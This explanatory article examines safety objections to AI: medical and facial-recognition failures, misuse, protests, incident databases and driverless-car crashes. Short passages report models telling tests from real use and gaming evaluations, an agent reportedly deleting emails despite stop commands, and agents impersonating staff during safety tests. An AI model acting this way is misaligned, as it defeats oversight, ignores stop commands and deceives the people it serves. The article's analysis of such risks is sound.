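# Safety concerns as grounds for opposing AI: accidents, failures and the case for precaution

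## What do critics mean when they call AI unsafe?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people used to think required human judgement, such as reading a scan, matching a face or answering a question in ordinary language. Most modern AI learns from examples instead of following rules written by hand. Many systems do a single job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI as systems that can perform a variety of tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the best-known ones.

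People who object to an AI system on safety grounds oppose it because it harms people or might harm them. Some safety objections concern deployment, which means putting a system into real use. Someone who objects to a hospital's use of a bad alarm, for example, is satisfied once the hospital switches it off. Other objections concern development, because the objector thinks a capable enough model could be dangerous inside the company that trains it, before any customer uses it.

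An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, uses slightly different terms. In its *Name it to tame it*, an "AI incident" leads directly or indirectly to actual harm, while an "AI hazard" could plausibly lead to an incident. "Hazard" is broader than "near miss" because it covers ongoing circumstances as well as events. The OECD also counts breaches of labour and intellectual property rights as harms, so a copyright violation can be an incident under its definition without being grounds for a safety objection.

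### The range of safety objections

The simplest complaint is that a system does its job badly. One well-documented case, from before chatbots, is a model that hospitals used to predict sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4% increase in mortality with each hour of delay in treatment. Epic, a maker of electronic health records, built the model to monitor patients' records and warn staff when sepsis looks likely. Version 1 became one of the most widely deployed models of its kind. Outside researchers then tested it on their own patients, and several of these external validations found that it performed poorly.

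Such checks usually measure the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of version 1 gave values from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is good.

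Epic released version 2 in November 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a clear improvement, but the study also found that a low share of the alerts were correct and that staff had to deal with a great many of them. Both findings can be true because sepsis is uncommon. If, hypothetically, 5 patients in 100 had sepsis and the model flagged 80% of them and 15% of everyone else, it would raise about 18 alerts, of which only 4 would be correct. Nurses who answer that many false alarms may be slower to respond to later alerts.

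Nurses are among the people who press this objection. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, opens with a fictional nurse whose shift is based on the experiences of real nurses. She deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one night, spends much of it correcting AI-written summaries and orders, and cannot find anyone with the power to override the scheduling system. A composite is weak evidence of how often AI harms patients, but it does show that the complaint on the ward is more about constant checking than a single disaster. Outside medicine, the familiar example of unreliable AI is a driverless car that hits somebody.

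Other critics object to unfair or wrongful decisions. Police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man living in Detroit, after a facial recognition system matched him to someone else. Activists took up the case, which Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* treats as one of the few early sparks of public resistance to AI. These critics are troubled by more than the error rate. Williams had not chosen to use the system, and a tool with a good average record can still concentrate its mistakes on one group. Civil rights organisations and AI ethics researchers make this argument, and governments have withdrawn some of their own algorithms after similar complaints.

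A newer objection is that AI harms vulnerable users, and parents are prominent among those who raise it. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise—and it's starting to turn violent* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that families have sued over deaths, including those of teenagers, that they blame on AI products. Critics who make this case often compare chatbots with medicines and want them tested before release, for example to see whether they make suicidal thoughts worse.

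In all of these cases the system fails the person it is supposed to serve or judge, but in misuse it may work exactly as its user wishes. Cyberattack is the better documented half of the misuse objection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that by the end of 2025 criminal groups and attackers associated with states were already using general-purpose AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a select group of companies because it judged the model too dangerous for the public. According to Nolan, the company said Mythos had found thousands of severe flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Those findings also let defenders repair the flaws, so a model's skill at hacking does not by itself determine whether attackers or defenders benefit.

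The biological half of the objection is that a chatbot could coach a beginner through laboratory work that normally takes long training. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule this out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 76 had only the internet, while 77 also had the leading models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that companies use to catch dangerous requests. The only instruction either group received was safety training and a short course on using AI.

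The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This counts against the claim that a chatbot of 2025 could turn a novice into a virologist, but it is weaker evidence than the headline result suggests because so few people finished. The researchers calculated that, with completion rates this low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. There were also signs that AI helped modestly. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and the researchers' pooled estimate, made afterwards, was a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large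 help).

The trial also cannot show that later models are equally unhelpful. Participants used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and other models of that period, with GPT-5 added partway through, and developers have since released much stronger models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. They mention newer biology tools that make fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, a task the participants' models often got wrong. The result also doesn't cover trained biologists, who are better placed to spot a wrong answer and ask again.

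Critics and defenders of AI also disagree about its military use. Google employees protested when their company joined Project Maven, a Pentagon initiative to use AI and drones in warfare, and Google backed out. Some opponents of military AI fear that a weapon will pick the wrong target. Better engineering can address that fear, but it doesn't address other objections. Some opponents would object more strongly to a weapon that always picked the right target, because they think no machine should make that choice or because they distrust whoever gives the orders.

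The last concern is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, judged that systems of that time lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk but were improving in relevant areas, such as working on their own. It also warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before deployment. Critics can now also cite incidents at the frontier companies in 2026. PauseAI, an international group that has campaigned since 2023 for a pause in frontier development, raises this objection, as do some of the people who build the models. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans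 within the next decade above 10%, in a post that appears in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page of an American campaign. His figure is an informed personal judgement, since there is no record of past cases from which to calculate it.

These objections vary widely in scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes individual and local harms, of which one public database holds more than 1,000 examples, from catastrophic harms, which affect around a tenth of the world's population, and existential harms, from which humanity could never recover. Researchers have tended to divide along the same line. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers on "AI ethics" with 1,780 on "AI safety". The ethics papers dealt mainly with injustice and tangible harms, and the safety papers mainly with anticipated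 risks from more capable systems, though the two literatures overlapped a good deal on transparency and weak governance. The Williams case therefore belongs to ethics in the narrow academic usage, but it is a safety matter in ordinary speech, because a man lost his liberty through a system's mistake.

### Other objections, and coalitions that mix them

Much opposition to AI has little to do with safety. The complaints in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* are that AI will take jobs, push up electricity rates, further enrich the wealthy and hurt the environment. Artists also object that companies copied their work without permission. One way to tell these complaints from safety objections is to ask whether the critic would still object if the system worked perfectly and never hurt anyone. An illustrator whose pictures went into a training set would, and so would a resident who has to pay more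 for power because of the data centre next door. Evidence about accidents can neither support nor refute their case, and a remedy that satisfied them, such as royalties or a separate power supply, would not change how safe the system is.

Some complaints combine a safety objection with other grievances. Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 veteran nurses and, according to their colleagues, replaced them with AI software. Health workers called a day of protest for 4 September 2026. *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI* (2026), published by the local site NJTODAY.NET, quotes a union official at the hospital who complained of both a broken contract and a threat to the quality of care. The complaint about the contract is a labour grievance, while the one about care is a safety objection and needs evidence about patients.

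Campaigners often mix the two deliberately, because it brings in more people. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Pull the Plug is a new group that *One year of PauseAI UK* describes as focused on the existing harms of AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at an estimated 300 at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. PauseAI (2026) formally demanded only that the heads of the leading companies publicly support a pause, but the speeches and placards covered much more. PauseAI's leaders spoke of extinction and autonomous weapons, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple spoke about corporate power, three picture-book makers carried a flag about theft, and many marchers brought up the water that data centres use. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes,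 told the marchers, "We do not agree on everything," but said they had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down.

The numbers have grown since. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts attendance at PauseAI's London rally on 21 November at around 1,000, although Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reports only "hundreds". Two weeks later the climate group Extinction Rebellion joined Pull the Plug for a march calling for AI regulation and a halt to data centre expansion. A head count measures support for slowing AI down, but it doesn't show how many attendees fear loss of control and how many fear for their jobs.

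*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) also combines safety concerns with other objections to AI. Its sponsors launched it on 4 March 2026, and Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, an announcement for the Future of Life Institute, presented them as a coalition of faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions and progressive organisations. Signatories include Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to President Obama. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported that the text has more than 30 principles under five themes. One theme, on keeping humans in charge, is almost entirely about safety. It calls for off-switches, independent oversight, and a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public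 support. Another theme concerns the distribution of money and power, opposing monopolies and government bailouts and asking for shared prosperity, so someone could sign because they care about one theme while only tolerating the other.

### How opponents act

The mildest form of resistance is refusing to use AI. In September 2026, New York City's schools banned pupils through eighth grade from using generative AI, according to a headline published alongside News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026).

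Protest is more visible, and its size varies widely by place. The walkout of 20 October 2026 spread across 50 US cities and college campuses, with dozens of students at one New York campus. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. The walkout's organiser, Irreplaceable, had launched only that August, with founders from climate activism, civil rights organisations and national unions. Nurses have gone further and broken the law peacefully. In August hundreds of them stopped traffic in eight cities to demand that hospitals cut ties with the data company Palantir, according to National Nurses United's *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand ‘Palantir Out!’* (2026).

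Lawsuits put individual harms before a judge, who can order compensation and force a company to hand over documents. By Nolan's account, resistance from residents blocked or delayed 20 proposed data centres, together worth $98 billion, between April and June 2025, and Axios reported a record number of cancellations in the first quarter of 2026. These local vetoes have been the most effective on AI so far, but they are among the least connected with its safety, because residents mostly cite power bills, water, and noise or dust from construction.

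Calls for a moratorium, a temporary halt that ends on a set date or when stated conditions are met, target the technology itself. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. New York State's proposed three-year moratorium instead covers permits for new data centres.

There has also been isolated violence. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect, who had a manifesto warning that AI would cause human extinction. Two days later someone fired a gun near the property, and it remained unclear whether Altman was the target. Most campaigners condemn such attacks. Some commentators blamed the firebombing on people who warn of extinction, but whether a warning might inspire a crime has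 no bearing on whether it is correct.

### The argument from failure

Behind most demands to restrict AI on grounds of safety lies an argument in four steps:

1. A system failed, and the failure hurt someone or nearly did.
2. The failure is typical of systems of that class.
3. Existing controls will not prevent a repeat, or something worse.
4. So governments should restrict the class.

A well-documented incident can establish that a system failed, but showing that the failure is typical takes much more evidence. Epic's first sepsis model did worse than chance in one validation and well in another, so a critic and a defender could each cite a hospital that supported their view. Similarly, one wrongful arrest doesn't show how many facial recognition searches the police ran without a wrongful arrest.

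The two sides can learn most from each other's examples when it comes to controls. Defenders of medical AI can point out that outsiders caught the weaknesses of Epic's model and that its successor did better. Critics can answer that outsiders checked the model only after its alarms were already running. They can also cite *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which notes that health systems commonly adopt such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

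Even if all of that is granted, the conclusion needs one more premise, that the restriction would do less harm than the systems do. If an alarm gets some septic patients treated an hour sooner, switching it off also harms patients. The scope of the restriction matters too. A rule that each hospital must validate the model locally is far narrower than a ban on predictive models in medicine, and evidence strong enough to justify the rule may be much too weak to justify the ban.

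No loss-of-control catastrophe has happened, so critics who fear one argue from near misses, laboratory results and theoretical reasoning instead. They add that waiting for one would be absurd because, as Grey and Segerie stress, nobody could learn from an existential disaster afterwards. Sceptics reply that predicting a failure is different from observing one, and that almost any technology would look forbidding by this standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma": governments may impose useless or harmful rules if they act early, but may leave their societies exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

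## What can records of failures show about how safe AI is?

Someone who suspects a failure is typical can look for similar cases in the AI Incident Database, a public archive that depends on volunteers and donations, or the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Both get their cases mainly from the news, so they are better at showing what kinds of failure happen than how often.

### How the databases collect cases

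Anyone can send a news report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether to include it. They group all reports about the same event into a single numbered incident. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), an alleged harm or near harm qualifies if the contributor can make a plausible case for it. The database therefore includes near misses and unproven accusations.

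The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The yearly figure stayed below 100 until 2022. By mid-November 2026, the newest incident was number 1828.

These numbers partly reflect the editors' own work. Atherton (2026), one of the editors, warns in *AI Incident Roundup* against treating clusters of new entries as a measure of how often harm occurs. The database gained 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of faked videos around the country's election and then searched back through the local press. Other new entries concerned old events, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. An earlier roundup by Atherton listed 108 additions for the three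 months to January 2026, so the pace had risen by more than a third, but the increase could reflect either more harm or more work by the editors.

The OECD's monitor has broader coverage. Its software scans news in many languages, sorts events into incidents and hazards, and writes a short justification for each label. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. In mid-November 2026, the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards.

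A critic would be badly wrong to cite that total as the number of times AI has hurt someone, because the software counted events that give no grounds for a safety objection. It labelled Qantas's plan to cut 850 office jobs an incident. It labelled Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre parts a hazard, although it recorded no reports of harm.

Both collections also leave out failures that journalists don't report. When a hospital's sepsis alarm fails to go off, for example, the patient's family may never learn that there was an alarm. Stanford HAI adds that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. Tools built on the database have the same gaps. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to sort the database's reports into categories, which makes the reports easier to search but doesn't add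 the missing ones.

Entries also vary in how much they cover. Discord, a chat platform, reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake in July 2026 because its automated moderation misjudged harmless images. All of those bans count as one incident, the same as a delivery robot hitting a bus shelter.

### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

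reported incidents = uses × failures per use × share of failures reported

The number of recorded failures depends on how much AI is used (exposure), how often it fails per use, and what share of failures is reported. Only the failure rate measures danger. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can tell from a raw count which of the three has changed. The count rose from 233 to 362, or about 55%. If use had grown by 25% and the share of failures reported had grown by 24%, the count would have risen by that much with no change in danger. Danger could also have grown faster than the count if reporters had lost interest in familiar kinds of failure.

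The number of recorded failures can vary enormously with how they are reported. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) compares two records of medical errors in New York State. A compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a voluntary national system received 176 from the state over a similar period. The hospitals were equally dangerous under both systems, so the gap came from the reporting.

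Similarly, between 2016 and 2021 the US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance. After it ordered companies to report such crashes, it recorded 522 in under two years. The order cannot account for the whole difference, because the first figure counts investigations and the second counts reports, and more of these cars were on the road by then. Still, plotting the two figures on one chart would make the change in reporting rules look like the start of a safety crisis.

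Other evidence on the trend is mixed. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed businesses directly, so their results don't depend on news coverage. The share of businesses reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those with incidents, the proportion that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%. That may be because the same companies were using AI more. The OECD says incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share doesn't measure safety either, since it would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about other AI topics, such as company profits.

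### Checking the news against a compulsory record

Driverless cars are a rare case in which researchers can check how closely news reports track failures. California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared 75 incidents involving self-driving technology from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025, with the state's collision reports.

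The monthly news and collision records were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Shifting the news record by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues then borrowed a method from epidemiologists, who often have to act on patchy case counts and so classify an outbreak by phase instead of waiting for an exact rate. The researchers defined six phases for AI harms, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", and used each record separately to assign every month a phase. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of 85 months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Some disagreement was inevitable because the database had no incidents in 54% of those months.

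Incident records based on news reports can be misleading. After Cruise, a robotaxi company, suspended its operations in October 2023, its collisions in the state's record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But in the news-based record, incidents involving driverless cars rose over the next six months. The researchers attributed the rise to a surge in media coverage.

They also tested whether 17 events in the history of driverless cars changed the level of incidents in the news record. Three were fatal crashes, eight were regulatory actions, three were company decisions and three were deployment milestones. For each event, they compared the average level in the six months before with the average in the six months after, using a t-test, which checks whether the gap between two averages is bigger than chance would normally produce. Because some of 17 tests may look significant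 by luck, they corrected for the number of tests. None of the events had a significant effect. The researchers had expected nine events to increase incidents and eight to reduce them, but only six of the changes were in the expected direction.

Abraham and colleagues suggest that companies react too quickly for a six-month average to show the damage. Uber, for example, stopped its tests within nine days of a fatal crash in 2018. They may be right, but their test had little chance of detecting an effect. Each average is based on six monthly counts, none higher than four. Some events also overlap. Uber's crash and its suspension fell in the same month, so their results are identical. The news record is too sparse to show whether crashes and regulations made a difference.

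For four of the years, the researchers could also divide incidents by miles driven. The number of incidents was flat and the rate per mile drifted down, which they took as a sign that the incidents reflected more driving rather than more danger. This is a reasonable guess, but the fall in the rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), and they divided incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone.

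Most AI systems have no measure of how much they are used, as a car has in its odometer. For deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video generated by AI, the researchers had to estimate exposure from the number of "stars" that users had given eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars measure interest in a tool, and nobody knows how many fakes each one represents.

They propose that experts interpret the reports using their knowledge of the field. To illustrate, they read the driverless-car entries themselves and identified when risk changed, including when Cruise arrived in 2022 and left in 2023. But they already knew that history, so the exercise does not show how well an expert panel would do with an unfamiliar technology.

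### What aviation does differently

Investigators learn far more from each accident in aviation. In the United States, operators must report significant crashes to the National Transportation Safety Board. Its investigators use flight recorders and other sensors to establish the root cause, then recommend changes. The board cannot force anyone to adopt them, but a separate regulator can.

Pilots, controllers and cabin crew also report near misses through a voluntary system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) calls it the gold standard of its kind. NASA runs the system on behalf of the aviation regulator. Because NASA does not regulate airlines and can keep reporters anonymous, pilots can admit mistakes without confessing to the regulator, which might punish them.

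The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation but has no investigators. Its creators hoped that companies would fill in the details, but most have not. Richards and colleagues found official responses for only 5.8% of the incidents added since the database began looking for them. They mention one study that learned a lot from a single AI failure, the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The study identified 24 sources of risk, some of them in the company's organisation and culture, and this was possible because public investigators had published their findings.

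Several researchers want AI incidents to be reported and investigated more as they are in aviation. Dixon and Frase propose compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from others who know of a problem, a way for the public to submit reports, and an independent board to investigate the worst cases. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, would limit compulsory reporting at first to a narrow set of severe events, because a vague duty to report everything could overwhelm regulators with poor data. Wei and Heim, who examined nine industries, warn against using the same system to learn from incidents and to punish people for them, since people who expect a fine will not report what they know.

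As of November 2025, according to Wei and Heim, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI, though the EU's had not yet taken effect. In November 2026, Australia's prime minister announced a regulator that would require rapid incident reporting, according to a summary in the OECD's monitor.

Better reporting would reveal more failures, and investigators could identify more of their causes. But nobody could calculate a failure rate unless companies also disclosed how much people use their systems. California's rules for driverless cars are unusual in requiring companies to report both failures and usage.

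### What a single failure shows

A made-up example shows why exposure matters. Suppose a class of AI systems is either bad, failing once in every 1,000 uses on average, or good, failing once in a million. An observer at first thinks there is a 10% chance that the class is bad, then learns that it has failed at least once.

If people have used it 1,000 times, a bad system would have had a 63% chance of failing by now, and a good one only 0.1%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, weighs each of these by how likely that kind of system was to begin with:

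P(bad, given a failure) = (0.10 × 0.632) ÷ (0.10 × 0.632 + 0.90 × 0.001) ≈ 0.99

One failure has raised the probability that the system is the more failure-prone kind from 10% to about 99%. But if people have used the system 10 million times, either kind would almost certainly have failed at least once, so learning that it has failed leaves the probability at about 10%.

| Uses so far | Chance of at least one failure if bad | Chance of at least one failure if good | Probability of "bad" after hearing of a failure | Expected failures, bad / good |
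|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 99% | 1 / 0.001 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 10% | 54% | 100 / 0.1 |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 63% | 15% | 1,000 / 1 |
| 10 million | almost 100% | almost 100% | 10% | 10,000 / 10 |

The last column shows that after 10 million uses a bad system would have failed about 10,000 times and a good one about ten, so even a rough count of failures would be enough to tell them apart. A headline about a single failure doesn't include that count, and usually leaves out the number of uses too. We can therefore learn very little from a story about a popular chatbot giving dangerous advice about how often it does so, whereas a failure in a new device's first week at one hospital should worry its doctors, because the device has had so few uses.

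The example doesn't account for how severe failures are. If each failure kills someone, ten deaths in 10 million uses might be too many, even for a system labeled "good". The example also assumes that each use is an independent trial with a fixed chance of failure, which is often untrue of AI.

### When one failure says something about others

Copies of an AI model share the same learned settings, so a situation that causes one to fail is likely to cause the others to fail too. By contrast, one driver running a red light gives other drivers no particular reason to worry about their own habits. Discord's 8,000 mistaken bans may be an example of AI copies failing in the same way. Another possible example, from Atherton's list, is that Waymo robotaxis reportedly entered closed construction zones on freeways in both Arizona and California.

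Shared faults strengthen the critic's inference in one respect, because a single well-understood failure can reveal a weakness in every copy of a system. Many copies can also cause harm at once, after a long quiet period, when they meet the same unfamiliar situation. For example, a million uses of a self-driving system on dry roads are a poor test of how it will handle snow. But the developer can send a repair to every copy, which nobody can do with human drivers.

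Identical copies of a system do not always fail together, because the setting also affects whether they fail, as it did for Epic's first sepsis model. Different products can also have similar weaknesses. In March 2026 a delivery robot made by Serve Robotics reportedly crashed into a Chicago bus shelter after failing to detect the glass. Two days later a robot from another company, Coco, reportedly crashed into a bus shelter in the same city. If glass was the problem both times, delivery robots as a class have this weakness, and repairing one company's robots would not fix the other's. Finding out would require investigating both crashes.

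A fault like this is at least easy to describe, and engineers can work on it by itself. New York officials dealt with a comparable problem in hospitals by using compulsory records to write new procedures against operating on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. Such events fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. The drop could be partly luck, because the numbers are small and cover only one year's change, but the approach is sound.

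The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that this approach does not work for some accidents. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, describes dangerous systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot follow at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step triggers the next so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. A system with both features will sooner or later have an accident that no one predicted, and adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the others. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

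Wei and Heim apply the theory to general-purpose AI and infer that severe incidents are inevitable over time. If they are right, critics have good reason to say that existing controls will not prevent a repeat. But the theory doesn't specify how often accidents happen, so it fits a system that fails once a century as well as one that fails every week. Commercial flying has become much safer over the decades even though airliners are complex and tightly coupled. Perrow himself recommended different policies for different technologies, abandoning nuclear power but only improving aviation.

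The theory fits some uses of AI better than others. If a chatbot drafts a letter and someone reads it before posting it, that person has plenty of opportunity to catch mistakes. An agent, an AI system that takes actions by itself, leaves less opportunity. In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director of AI alignment at Meta despite commands to stop. A network of agents acting on one another's output would fit Perrow's theory even better.

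### What a clean record shows

Use without failures can also be evidence that a system is safe. In the example above, 1,000 uses without a failure would lower the probability that the system is bad from 10% to about 4%, and 10,000 would lower it to about five in a million. This holds only if somebody would have noticed a failure. Abraham and colleagues make this point when they define their first phase, in which nobody has yet recorded any harm, by calling it "absence of evidence", not "evidence of absence".

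People who fear loss of control have a more basic reason to discount a clean record, because a model too weak to escape its developers' control will have one whether or not a stronger version would try to escape. The record therefore cannot show which is true, just as one failure in 10 million uses could not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models have become better at telling tests from real use, which would add to the worry.

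Sceptics answer that, by this reasoning, no record, however long, could count against the fear, because critics can always say that the next model will be different. Gailmard and colleagues, who favour more reporting, complain of a "data vacuum" that makes it hard to separate speculative dangers from proven ones. The sceptics are right that the critics' reasoning makes the fear hard to test, but the fear could still be correct.

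Critics can make their case easier to test by saying in advance what they expect to see before a catastrophe. They might predict that the number of unauthorised actions per 1,000 test runs will rise as models become more capable. If that rate fell over several generations of stronger models, their case would be weaker, provided the models were not recognising the tests. Checking such a prediction requires the number of failures and the number of runs for each model, which public reports often lack. Incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database concerns agents that tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff while another firm was running safety tests in October 2026. Epoch's report does not name the models or their developers, so readers cannot tell whether these models behaved worse than earlier ones.

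## What happened after driverless cars hurt people?

Use of driverless cars can be measured in miles driven, while most AI systems lack such a measure, and the American company Waymo publishes its mileage. Two accidents shaped the argument before Waymo's record was long enough to study. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged another along a San Francisco street in 2023.

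### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains second by second why it didn't. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then alternated between the two before switching to "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it treated her as stationary or predicted that she would continue along the next lane. It never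 classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software determined that she was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. After the delay, the car could brake hard only if that would prevent the crash entirely, and by then it was too late. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

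Volvo's automatic brakes might have saved Herzberg, but Uber switched them off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of her crossing. The brakes prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo stood to benefit from a favorable result, but investigators agreed that switching the brakes off had removed a safeguard.

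The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent about a third of the drive looking down, including five of the last six seconds, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

Investigators also blamed Uber. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching it, a well-known problem called automation complacency, and Uber had done little to counter it. The company had cut the crew of each test car from two to one a few months earlier. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the footage, and it had no safety division. Investigators also listed as factors that Herzberg, who had drugs in her blood, had crossed where she should not have, and that Arizona had supervised the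 tests too loosely.

American drivers cover about 92 million miles for every death, and Uber's test fleet had covered only a few million. A death that early is strong evidence that Uber's system, as the company ran it, was far more dangerous than an ordinary driver, but much weaker evidence about other companies' cars. There was little sign of this danger in Uber's earlier record. In the 18 months before the fatal crash, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber.

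Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. In May Uber closed its Arizona operation, though METRO Magazine reported that it planned to continue limited testing in Pittsburgh and California. Uber resumed road testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car now carried two employees and kept Volvo's automatic braking system switched on, and Uber had removed the one-second delay before braking. When Uber ran the crash through its revised software, the simulated car started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and missed the pedestrian.

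The crash caused the shutdown, but Uber could have made most of the changes that followed before anyone was hurt. Uber sold its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, in December 2020. It was getting rid of several loss-making businesses at the time, so the crash can explain only part of that decision.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, threw her into the path of a robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi, run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, struck her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her another 20 feet, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). A human driver in the robotaxi's place might also have hit her, but most would have got out to look before moving the car.

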